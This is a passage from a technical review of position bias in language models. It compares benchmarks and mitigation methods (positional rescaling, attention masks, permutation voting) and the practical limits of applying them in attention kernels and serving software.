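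Training may not improve longer answers at all. Brown and McIlroy split 20-sentence extracts from company reports into four groups each and had a Llama 2 chat model summarise them. Summaries in the new format were much worse than ordinary ones, and training on multiple-choice questions did not help. In the example they print, the summary covers little beyond one of the four groups. Consecutive passages of a report are a hard case because their order affects their meaning. On ordinary text, training in the new format did no more harm than ordinary fine-tuning. Perplexity rose from 12.66 to 12.76 in the base model and fell in the chat model, which they read as a possible sign that the chat model had lost some of its instruction training.

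One model may be able to handle both masks. Ma and colleagues trained a model on every example twice, once with separate blocks and once with ordinary attention. With ordinary attention, this model averaged 71.8% on the four question-answering tests, slightly above a model trained only with ordinary attention. Its MMLU score was 63.0%, compared with 63.7% before fine-tuning. The clearest loss was on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. With the new mask, which put each solved example in its own block, the model scored 65.3%, about 3 points lower than with ordinary attention before fine-tuning.

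## How much do these methods help on long tasks and on recent models?

Most of the gains reported so far come from models released in 2023 and 2024, many of which had large gaps to close. A method that only levels the accuracy curve can raise every place to the level of the best one and no further. With $P$ places, the most it can add to the mean is

$$\max_p a_p - \frac{1}{P}\sum_p a_p \;\le\; \frac{P-1}{P}\cdot\text{gap}.$$

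For GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023, this headroom was 14.7 points. For the largest recent models, a similar test leaves only about 2.

Li and colleagues measured the gap in eight recent models, from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. For each language, they used 500 questions and tested the usual five positions among 20 documents. The table gives the gap in points when the models answered without a long reasoning phase.

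| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

In English, removing all position bias would add at most 5.4 points for the smallest model and 1.7 for GPT-5.2. Sampling noise alone can produce much of a 2-point gap, but most of the curves are still U-shaped, which suggests that some real bias remains. Model size explains only part of the pattern. The English gap hardly changes above 30 billion parameters, and in Arabic both DeepSeek models have gaps above 6 points, compared with 2.3 for Qwen3-8B.

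The curves flattened further when the two DeepSeek models reasoned at length before answering. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which reasoning helped DeepSeek-V3.2. In 25 of them, the version without reasoning failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 18 it did not cite the most relevant one. They found no clear explanation for the other 22. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from comparing documents. Reasoning may also help by restating a distant passage close to the answer, but they did not test this.

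### Random distractors and near misses

Li and colleagues drew the other 19 documents at random from the same dataset, whereas Liu and colleagues used passages that a retrieval system had ranked as highly relevant. The two tests had no models in common. The fall from 22 points to about 2 therefore reflects easier prompts as well as better models.

The choice of distractors can greatly affect the measured position bias. *Lost but Not Only in the Middle* (Hutter, Rau and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models with near misses from a keyword search and with random documents. With five documents per question, moving the answer from first to last place lowered Llama-2-7B's score by 12.5% among near misses, but by only 1.2% among random documents. The same move raised Mixtral-8x7B's score by 6.8% and 2.0%, respectively. With random documents, the three larger models in the study showed no significant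 position bias.

Zehle and Aßenmacher (2026), in *Can Calibration of Positional Encodings Enhance Long Context Utilization?*, followed Liu and colleagues' set-up with two models from 2024 and extended it to 100 documents, or about 16,000 tokens. Another model judged whether each response was correct. The table shows accuracy in percent by the answer's relative position in the input. The last three columns are calculated from the others.

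| Model, documents | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% | Mean | Gap | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 20 | 45.5 | 48.2 | 46.3 | 49.1 | 49.9 | 47.8 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 50 | 36.5 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 38.9 | 48.2 | 40.8 | 11.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 100 | 27.5 | 31.5 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 44.5 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 20 | 57.9 | 52.7 | 56.0 | 55.4 | 56.2 | 55.6 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
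| Qwen2.5-14B, 50 | 57.7 | 51.6 | 54.1 | 51.9 | 55.3 | 54.1 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 100 | 56.9 | 50.9 | 53.1 | 51.9 | 56.6 | 53.9 | 5.9 | 3.0 |

Llama's gap quadrupled between 20 and 100 documents, while Qwen's barely changed. A small gap at 20 documents therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap in longer prompts, even for a model with a 128,000-token context window (the longest input it accepts).

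The hardest test for newer models varies where the question appears in the prompt. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) hid one school mathematics problem among other text and compared accuracy when the problem was at the end, in the middle, or in both places. In the results below, the other text was a set of unanswered problems, and the prompt was 8,000 tokens long.

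| Accuracy (%) | End | Middle | Middle and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 68 | 96 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98 | 78 | 98 |
| GLM-5.1 | 100 | 64 | 96 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 44 | 100 |

All the models except GLM-5.1 reasoned before answering, so reasoning did not prevent the drop. But when the surrounding problems are unanswered, a model also has to work out which problem to solve. Across the five older models in the study, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to a surrounding problem. When the surrounding problems came with worked solutions, three of the four newer models stayed within 4 points of their end-position accuracy, even at 64,000 tokens. Zhang, Huang and colleagues accept that the failure may be due more to distraction than to position. Each figure is also based on only 50 problems. The test is therefore weak evidence that models overlook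 documents in the middle, and levelling attention might not fix the failure.

### An independent comparison on automotive data

*What Works for 'Lost-in-the-Middle' in LLMs?* (Gupte, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) is a rare comparison of these methods by researchers who did not develop them. The researchers, who work at General Motors, built a test called GM-Extract from descriptions of 92 control variables used in vehicles. Each prompt contains 22 or 25 of these descriptions, written either as key-value lists or as paragraphs, and is about 4,000 tokens long. The model must return a fact about one variable and name the document that contains it.

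They applied Ms-PoE and Yu et al.'s channel scaling to Vicuna-7B, a chat model, and to Llama-2-7B, which had no instruction training. The table gives average accuracies over positions, in percent.

| Model and format | What the model must give | Unchanged | Ms-PoE | Channel scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, key-value | Document | 35 | 46 | 47 |
| Vicuna, key-value | Fact | 53 | 60 | 65 |
| Vicuna, paragraphs | Document | 63 | 61 | 59 |
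| Vicuna, paragraphs | Fact | 72 | 77 | 71 |
| Llama 2, key-value | Document | 24 | 21 | 14 |
| Llama 2, key-value | Fact | 64 | 55 | 54 |
| Llama 2, paragraphs | Document | 28 | 31 | 23 |
| Llama 2, paragraphs | Fact | 79 | 74 | 71 |

The methods raised accuracy in 6 of the 16 comparisons and lowered it in 10. Both methods helped Vicuna with key-value lists, a kind of task where the original papers also reported their largest gains. With paragraphs, the effect on Vicuna was small or negative. Llama 2 lost accuracy in all but one case. Gupte and colleagues suspect that the changes interact badly with a model that has not learned to follow instructions.

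A higher average did not always mean less bias. When Vicuna had to name the document in a key-value list, its accuracy gap across the six individually reported positions rose from 50 to 62 points with Ms-PoE and fell to 45 with channel scaling. Llama 2's average on the same task fell slightly with Ms-PoE, but its accuracy rose from 18% to 50% for the first document and fell from 44% to 29% for the tenth. This roughly matches the theory of the causal mask, which predicts that weakening the preference for recent text helps the start of the prompt more than the middle.

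These percentages are less precise than they look because Gupte and colleagues used only ten questions, though they ran every setting 50 times. Repeating a question does not show how a method would do on others, so differences of a few points could easily change with a different set of ten.

Replacing Vicuna with an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B made a larger difference than either method. Llama named the right document in 96% of the key-value cases and 99% of the paragraph cases, and returned the right fact in 98% and 76%. A modified Vicuna could match only the 76%. With 12,000 tokens, Llama's accuracy at naming the document fell to 84% and 89%. Gupte and colleagues did not apply the white-box methods to Llama, so their comparison does not show whether the methods could recover that loss.

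### Stretching positions on newer models

Zehle and Aßenmacher modified newer models. Their framework, CALIOPE, adds gaps to the positions that RoPE receives and requires no training. The Moses variant leaves 10,000 unused positions between the first and second half of the documents, so that no document lies in the middle of the range. Decay puts the largest gaps between the early documents, and Hourglass puts them between the middle ones. The results below are for 100 documents.

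| Variant | Llama-3.1-8B mean | Llama-3.1-8B gap | Qwen2.5-14B mean | Qwen2.5-14B gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 34.3 | 17.1 | 53.9 | 5.9 |
| Moses | 50.8 | 2.0 | 53.0 | 3.7 |
| Decay | 50.3 | 5.3 | 52.7 | 6.4 |
| Hourglass | 49.8 | 14.5 | 46.3 | 17.1 |

Moses nearly removed Llama's gap between positions and raised its mean score by 16.5 points. Closing the gap alone could have added only 10.3 points, so Moses must also have helped in some other way. Llama scored higher on 100 documents with Moses than on 20 documents without it.

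Ms-PoE makes early documents look nearer to the question, while Moses makes the first half look 10,000 tokens farther away. Yet Moses raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 27.5% to 50.1% when the answer was in the first document. If long-term decay were the main reason this model neglects early documents, moving them farther away should have lowered its accuracy. The result fits Barbero and colleagues' argument that RoPE does not force attention to fade with distance, and it gives a reason to doubt that methods designed to counter decay will transfer to Llama 3.1.

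The benefit also depended on the task. On questions that require two facts hidden in 8,000 tokens of other text, Moses raised Qwen's accuracy from 25.3% to 38.3% but lowered Llama's from 12.5% to 10.8%, the reverse of the pattern with single facts. On prompts with no irrelevant text, where there was little position bias to correct, Hourglass cut Llama's accuracy from 34.5% to 16.4%. Zehle and Aßenmacher had not tuned the size of the empty stretches, so tuning it might reduce such losses. For now, anyone using the method would need to test it on each combination of model and task.

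### Curves with other shapes

A correction designed for a U-shaped curve can do harm when the curve has another shape. In Hutter and colleagues' tests with near misses, Llama-2-7B and Solar-10.7B generally did worse when the answer came late, while Mixtral did worse when it came early. On HotpotQA questions with five documents, Llama 2 did best with the answer in second, third or fourth place, so moving attention from the ends to the middle would not have helped.

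The shape can also change with the length of the prompt. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, measured length as a share of each model's context window:

$$L_{\text{rel}} = \frac{L_{\text{input}}}{L_{\max}}.$$

One study tested six open models with context windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, placing a short relevant text at the start, middle or end of prompts that filled between 6% and 100% of the window. When the prompt filled no more than about half the window, accuracy was lowest for text in the middle. In longer prompts, accuracy for text at the start fell to the level of the middle or below, while accuracy for text at the end stayed fairly stable. In a full window, models tended to do better the closer the text was to the end.

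The share of the context window that a prompt fills may explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies. Twenty documents take about 3,000 tokens, which is nearly three quarters of Llama 2's window but only about 2% of a 128,000-token window. In Yu and colleagues' test with 20 documents, the Llama 2 models did best with the last document, while the versions of Vicuna with 16,000-token windows favoured the first. But the share cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B strongly favoured the end in Zehle and Aßenmacher's test when the prompt filled only about an eighth of its window.

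If Veseli and colleagues are right, compressing positions should help most when the window is nearly full, because it weakens the preference for recent text. Many of Ms-PoE's gains come from models with windows of about 4,000 tokens and prompts that filled much of the window. With the same short prompts, a model with a long window should have less of this preference to correct.

Veseli and colleagues also asked whether reasoning has a position bias of its own. They paired each reasoning question with a simpler one about a fact it depended on. Llama-3.1-70B answered 76% of the reasoning questions correctly when it got the simpler question right, but only 42% when it did not. When models had found the fact, their reasoning accuracy varied much less with position. Helping a model find information should therefore also help it reason with that information, at least when all the relevant text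 is in one place.

### What the usual tests leave out

Most tests of position bias hide one fact and ask for a short answer. With several facts, the distance between them may matter as well as their distance from the question, and the opposite results for Llama and Qwen on two-fact questions show that success with one fact does not guarantee success with two. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) placed the parts of a harmful request in different regions of a prompt and found that their position hardly affected the models' safety behaviour. However, the study measured refusals, and a stable refusal rate could hide differences in what the models retrieve.

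Ms-PoE's fixed scaling factors may suit the start of a long answer better than the end, because the model's own text increases the distance between the documents and the next word. An average score for a summary cannot reveal this, since it does not show which documents the later sentences drew on.

The document tests for Ms-PoE, LPES, MoICE, PINE and RoToR used at most 30 retrieved passages, or roughly 4,500 tokens. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave AI assistants histories about 90 times as long, each containing some 400,000 tokens of one user's activity across social media, chats and a calendar. They tested eight set-ups based on GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5-Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all were least accurate when the earliest supporting evidence lay at a middle distance from the question.

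Jiang and colleagues caution that they did not fully control position, because an interest that first appears early has more chances to reappear later. Another reason not to attribute the dip to RoPE or the mask is that it also appeared when the assistant used a summary of a few thousand tokens or searched the history with tools instead of reading all of it. The model could have left information out of the summary, or the search could have missed it, and changing attention in the final prompt cannot recover information that the prompt does not contain.

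Order also matters in such histories. For example, it matters whether a user lost interest in a hobby before or after booking a course. PINE and RoToR are therefore unsuitable for the whole history, though they could still be applied to a set of search results within it.

There is even less evidence at a million tokens. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, note that the technical report on Kimi K3 gives benchmark scores at that length but no measurements of accuracy by position. The model's design also limits what these methods could do. Kimi K3 has no rotary positions to rescale, and 69 of its 93 layers replace ordinary attention with a running state of fixed size. Those layers have no softmax weights to recalibrate, and they process tokens in order, so changing the mask in the remaining layers would not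 make the output order-invariant.

Developers' published results do little to fill these gaps. Zhang, Huang and colleagues examined 11 long-context benchmarks and found none that controlled the position of a reasoning task, the surrounding text and the length together. They also looked for seven families of long-context tests in the main result tables for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, and found none of them.

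### Are the methods still needed?

Li and colleagues make the strongest case that larger models and longer reasoning are making these methods less necessary. They describe models that reason at length as "nearly immune to position bias", and their document test leaves little room for improvement in English even without reasoning. In the GM-Extract comparison, too, a newer model did far better than a modified older one of about the same size. Better training data can also help small models, without a new mask or encoding. *LongCrafter* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on new long-context examples and reports near-perfect retrieval at all five tested places among 20 documents. With other training sets, accuracy for late documents fell to about 71% and 40%.

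This case rests mainly on finding one relevant document among a few that are easy to rule out. Li and colleagues' own multiple-choice results are less reassuring when a model must answer at once. On English MMLU questions, moving the correct answer between options A and D produced these gaps, in points:

| Model | Immediate answer | Step-by-step answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
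| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Asking for step-by-step answers reduced the gap for most models, but the longer answers take more time and money. A method such as LPES, which adds no running time, is most attractive where reasoning would be too slow or expensive. Other languages remain harder. In Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even with step-by-step answers, although DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of only 2.2. A white-box method might not fully close such a gap, because the test changes the answer's letter along with its position.

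Pairwise judging provides the best evidence that position bias persists in the strongest models. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a sound plan for a machine-learning experiment and a copy with one added flaw, and showed each pair in both orders. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 chose the sound plan in about 86 to 88% of single comparisons, but chose it in both orders for only 78 to 79% of the pairs. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 66% and 43%. A model that changes its choice when the order is reversed is right in one of the two comparisons, so these figures imply that Opus 4.6 changed its choice on about 46% of the pairs, and the two newer models on roughly one in six.

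These shares are higher than they would be on ordinary pairs, because Ebadian and colleagues removed items that some models solved in both orders. They also sampled each answer only once, so some changes are random. But when a model got only one order right, it was usually the one with the sound plan first, which random variation would not explain.

Other studies of judges report large differences between models:

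- In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping two summaries reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1 when the judge had to pick a winner.
- *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the share of wins for the first response departed from one half. The departure was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen3-8B. Reasoning models generally had smaller departures, but not zero.
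- *BayesJudge* (2026) found almost no preference for either position in DeepSeek-V4-Flash but a strong preference for the second item in Claude Haiku 4.5.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds that position bias occurs mostly on close pairs, where there may be little difference in quality to detect. So a high reversal rate does not mean that an order-invariant judge would be much more accurate.

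The two readings therefore rest on different tasks, and neither is backed by a direct test of the methods on current models. GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 have open weights and reverse many verdicts, but the most recent models in the reported tests of PINE as a judge are Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. For document questions, a direct test would need to compare a recent small model using LPES or channel scaling with the same model given time to reason. It would also need to include near-miss distractors and report the running time of each approach.

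## Who can use these methods, and what can users of closed models do?

White-box methods differ in how much control they need over the software that runs the model.

| Method | Positions | Mask | Internal values it reads or changes | Examples or training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single scaling factor, Moses | Same change in every layer | – | – | Tests to choose the size of the change |
| LPES | One factor per layer | – | – | About 200 labelled examples |
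| Ms-PoE | One factor per head | – | Reads the last token's attention | None with the default range |
| MoICE | Seven RoPE bases in each head | – | Merges attention weights | 1,000 samples to train the routers |
| Set-Based Prompting | Segments share positions | Blocks attention between segments | – | None |
| PINE | Depend on the attending token | Bidirectional between segments | Reads attention computed without RoPE | None |
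| Channel scaling | – | – | Rescales one hidden-state channel | 100 labelled examples |
| Attention calibration | – | – | Reads and rescales attention weights | Extra runs with a dummy document |

An ordinary text interface does not let users change token positions or the attention mask. Users send text and get back text, sometimes with word probabilities. A fine-tuning service that accepts only example texts does not allow these changes either, since it changes only the model's weights.

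No wording of a prompt can reproduce structured prompting, Set-Based Prompting or superposition prompting, despite their names, because all three change the attention computation. Superposition prompting runs documents through the model along parallel paths. When Ma and colleagues tested it without further training on their four question-answering sets, it averaged 39.3%, compared with 71.3% for ordinary attention.

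### Masks and attention scores in fast kernels

Someone who has a model's weights can change anything in principle, but fast software makes some changes difficult. The simplest attention kernel (a routine that runs on a GPU) stores an attention weight for every pair of tokens. For 32,000 tokens, that is about a billion attention weights per head, or 66 GB for a layer with 32 heads at two bytes per weight. FlashAttention and similar kernels avoid storing them all by processing the pairs in small blocks and keeping only running totals, so they do not return the full set of attention weights.

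This is a minor problem for Ms-PoE, which needs only the last token's attention weights. These take up 64 KB per head and are easy to compute separately. PINE needs totals over all pairs of tokens in different documents. Someone could write a special kernel to add these up block by block.

Custom masks have better support. According to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, the guide to attention in the widely used Transformers library, users can supply a mask with a value for every pair of tokens with PyTorch's built-in attention or the basic implementation, but not with FlashAttention-2. This mask applies equally to all heads, which is enough for Set-Based Prompting and for the mask in PINE.

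The mask's format is easy to get wrong. If the mask contains decimal numbers, the software adds them to the attention scores, so 0 allows attention and minus infinity blocks it. Entering the earlier seven-token table as decimal 1s and 0s would therefore block nothing and only multiply the weights of the allowed tokens by about 2.7 before normalisation. Hugging Face warns that if a user adds a custom attention function without a matching mask function, the library passes no mask at all, so even the causal rule can be lost. Swapping two segments is a quick check for an order-invariant method, because the output should stay the same apart from rounding.

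Adding numbers to attention scores is also useful for structured prompting. With ten groups of examples, the method has to multiply the weights of the question's tokens by ten, which it can do by adding $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ to their scores.

A stored mask grows with the square of the prompt length and takes about 1 GB for 32,000 tokens, even at one byte per pair of tokens. FlexAttention, a part of PyTorch, avoids storing the mask by accepting a short rule that defines it. Colfax Research's *A User’s Guide to FlexAttention in FlashAttention CuTe DSL* includes a rule that allows attention only between tokens with the same document label. Adding the causal rule and an exception for text outside the documents gives the mask of Set-Based Prompting. FlexAttention works out in advance which blocks of the attention matrix it can skip. This takes a lot of computation, but all layers can share the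 result.

FlexAttention, PyTorch's tool for flexible attention masks, used to run at roughly 60% of FlashAttention-3's speed on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, according to PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4*. A version released in March 2026 uses FlashAttention-4 kernels and processes document masks 1.4 to 1.9 times faster on an H200, a Hopper GPU. This version requires a Hopper or newer Blackwell GPU and a development build of PyTorch.

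Skipping blocks may save less time when passages are short. On Blackwell GPUs, the smallest block the kernel can skip is 256 by 128 tokens, while the documents in the usual 20-document test have about 150 tokens each. Many blocks will therefore contain some allowed token pairs, and the kernel has to process those blocks. According to PyTorch, looking up a document label for every token can also slow the kernel down.

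FlexAttention cannot make PINE's position changes because its rules adjust a score after the kernel has multiplied the query by the key, when RoPE has already rotated both. PINE also needs the same key at different positions for different queries, but the kernel uses one version of each key for all queries.

### Serving software and stored keys

Companies that run open models for many users normally use serving software such as vLLM, which supports only some kinds of mask. vLLM's *Attention Backend Feature Support* has no entry for a user-supplied mask. It lists kernels that support fully bidirectional attention and a few that let the tokens of an image attend to one another within an otherwise causal prompt. Neither pattern matches PINE's mask, which stays causal within each document.

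The image pattern shows how such a mask could be served efficiently. For Gemma 4, vLLM can use a flexible kernel for the parts of the prompt that need bidirectional attention and a faster one for ordinary text and generation, with both using the same stored keys. A developer could build something similar for documents. The underlying kernels sometimes support more features than the serving software does. For example, AMD's *What is FlashInfer?* lists custom masks as a supported feature of FlashInfer, a kernel library that vLLM uses.

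Stored keys cause a separate difficulty, because models normally save them after rotation. Moving a stored key from position $m$ to position $m'$ takes one more rotation:

$$R(m'\theta_k)\,\mathbf{k} = R\big((m'-m)\theta_k\big)\,R(m\theta_k)\,\mathbf{k}.$$

If RoPE rotates keys by 30 degrees per token, a key saved at position 3 has been rotated 90 degrees, and rotating it another 210 degrees moves it to position 10. When Ma and colleagues trained a model without this extra rotation for its stored passages, its average accuracy was 68.1% instead of 70.0%. FlashInfer can also apply RoPE during the attention computation, so keys can be saved unrotated.

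These solutions work when a key has one position for the whole prompt, but in PINE a key's position can change with every generated token. For a prompt with 3,000 document tokens and a 500-token answer, ordinary inference performs 3,000 document-key rotations for each set of keys in each layer. PINE may need up to 1.5 million rotations for each head while generating the answer.

PINE also limits the reuse of stored keys and values between prompts. With a causal mask, two prompts that start with the same text can share the keys and values for that text. PINE uses bidirectional attention between documents, so replacing one of 20 documents changes the vectors of the other 19, and the model must process them all again. Methods that keep documents separate do not have this problem.

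Even Ms-PoE can conflict with the way newer models store keys. In Llama 3 8B, 32 heads share eight sets of keys, so each stored key serves four heads. Ms-PoE may give those four heads different scaling factors, and the software must then keep or compute up to four rotated versions of the key. LPES avoids this by using the same factor throughout a layer.

### Open models with other attention designs

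Methods that rescale positions depend on how much of the attention score RoPE affects. In one layout that vLLM supports for DeepSeek-style models, RoPE rotates only 64 of the 192 entries in each query and key. A scaling factor changes the effect of those 64 entries, while the other 128 contribute the same amount at every distance. Another supported layout has no rotated entries, so there is nothing to rescale. *Mitigating Position Bias in Transformers via Layer-Specific Positional Embedding Scaling* tests three models that all use RoPE, and its results may not carry over to these layouts.

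Some models also restrict which tokens can receive attention. In the sparse layers of MiniMax M3, a component called an indexer scores blocks of stored tokens. According to vLLM, attention then covers only the highest-scoring blocks, plus fixed blocks at the start of the text and near the current token. This has three consequences for position bias:

- The selection rule could itself favour the two ends of a prompt, because text in the middle has to compete for a place.
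- Recalibrating attention weights cannot help a document that the indexer has left out.
- Reordering documents changes which tokens share a block, so a new mask and new positions would not be enough for order invariance.

DeepSeek V4 has its own combination of a compressor, an indexer and sliding-window attention. vLLM lists no kernels that support bidirectional attention for DeepSeek V4 or for the sparse layers of MiniMax M3. Kimi K3 departs even further from the older design because it has no rotary positions.

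The easiest models to modify are therefore mostly older or smaller ones that use RoPE and full attention in every layer, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

### Who benefits from open weights?

Users who are allowed to download a model may not have the hardware to run it. DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, so its weights alone would fill twenty 80 GB GPUs at one byte per parameter. Many users will reach such a model through an API, where they have no more control over the attention mask than with GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues tested the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models through APIs.

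In their results, whether the open or the closed model was more biased depended on the test. On multiple-choice questions with step-by-step answers, the average gap over four languages other than English was 2.6 points for the open model, DeepSeek-V4, and 9.2 for the closed model, GPT-5.2. In the 20-document test, GPT-5.2 had the smaller average gap.

The choice between an open and a closed model depends on overall accuracy as well as position bias. If a closed model is ten points more accurate on a task than the best open model a user can run, a method that adds three points to the open model will not change the decision. White-box methods are most useful to people who already have a reason to run a small or medium-sized model themselves, such as keeping data private, reducing costs or getting fast answers.

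Providers of closed models could also apply the methods. LPES would be the simplest, because it adds no running time and requires no information about document boundaries. PINE and Set-Based Prompting would need an interface in which users mark the interchangeable parts of a prompt.

Ma and colleagues, two of whom work at Tencent, describe using separate blocks in an unreleased game. They divided the game's state into more than 300 blocks and recomputed only those that had changed. The average wait for the first token fell from 2,800 to 100 milliseconds with no loss of accuracy. Their aim was speed, and they do not report any effect on position bias.

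### Running several orders and voting

Users of closed models can run the same prompt with its segments in different orders and combine the answers. Trying every order of $k$ segments takes $k!$ runs, while rotating the list takes only $k$.

| Segments | Runs for every order | Runs for rotations only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 24 | 4 |
| 20 | $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ | 20 |

Two candidate responses are easy to test in both orders, and running all 24 orders of four answer options may be acceptable for an important multiple-choice question. Testing every order of 20 documents would take about 77,000 years at a million runs per second. Testing only rotations is practical, but Yuan and Yuan showed that it leaves some order effects in place.

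Another option is to sample several orders at random and take a majority vote. If a model answers a question correctly in 70% of its possible orders, a majority vote over five random orders is correct 84% of the time. If the model is correct in only 40% of orders, the vote is correct 32% of the time. Like order invariance, voting makes answers more consistent without necessarily raising accuracy.

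If a user compares two segments in both orders and the verdicts conflict, the result is a tie. In Ebadian and colleagues' test, this would leave nearly half of the pairs undecided for Claude Opus 4.6. If the interface returns probabilities, the user can average them across the two orders and choose the segment with the higher average. Otherwise, the disagreement is a sign that a person or a stronger model should check the pair.

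Voting is harder when the answer is a paragraph, because two good answers rarely have the same wording. Wang and colleagues note that researchers have mostly used permutation for classification and single-token answers. They also tried an older calibration method that adjusts output probabilities, but it produced unusable text in open-ended generation. They attribute this to the method's assumption that all tokens should be equally likely.

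A user who only needs the same answer regardless of document order can sort the documents by a fixed rule before each run instead of voting.

### Placing evidence and allowing time to reason

A search system usually ranks its results, so a user can put the most promising documents where the model performs best, often at the beginning and end of the list. For example, the user can put the top-ranked document first, the second-ranked document at the end, the third-ranked document in second position, and so on, which leaves the lowest-ranked documents in the middle.

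Reordering the documents adds no model runs, but its benefit depends on the ranking and on how the model's accuracy varies with position. For example, Llama-3.1-8B strongly favoured the end of a 100-document prompt, so the second-best document, placed last, would have had a better position than the best one. A short test with known answers can show which positions a model favours. Reordering helps little when accuracy is nearly the same at every position, and it cannot help a judge model choose between two responses, because the user does not know in advance which is better.

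Letting the model reason before it answers also works through an ordinary interface and needs only one run. This reduces the gap in many tests, but Li and colleagues warn that the delay may be impractical in real-time applications. Longer reasoning did not always improve accuracy. DeepSeek-V4 scored lower on multiple-choice questions in its thinking mode than without it, perhaps because it reasoned too much about simple questions.

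Adding solved examples to the prompt is less reliable. When the models answered English multiple-choice questions immediately, five examples increased the gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Li and colleagues suggest that the correct letters in the examples may have been unevenly distributed. Examples with step-by-step solutions kept the gap small for most models, but GPT-5.2's rose from 3.6 to 8.1 points. Anyone who adds examples should therefore vary the position of the correct answer and measure the gap again.
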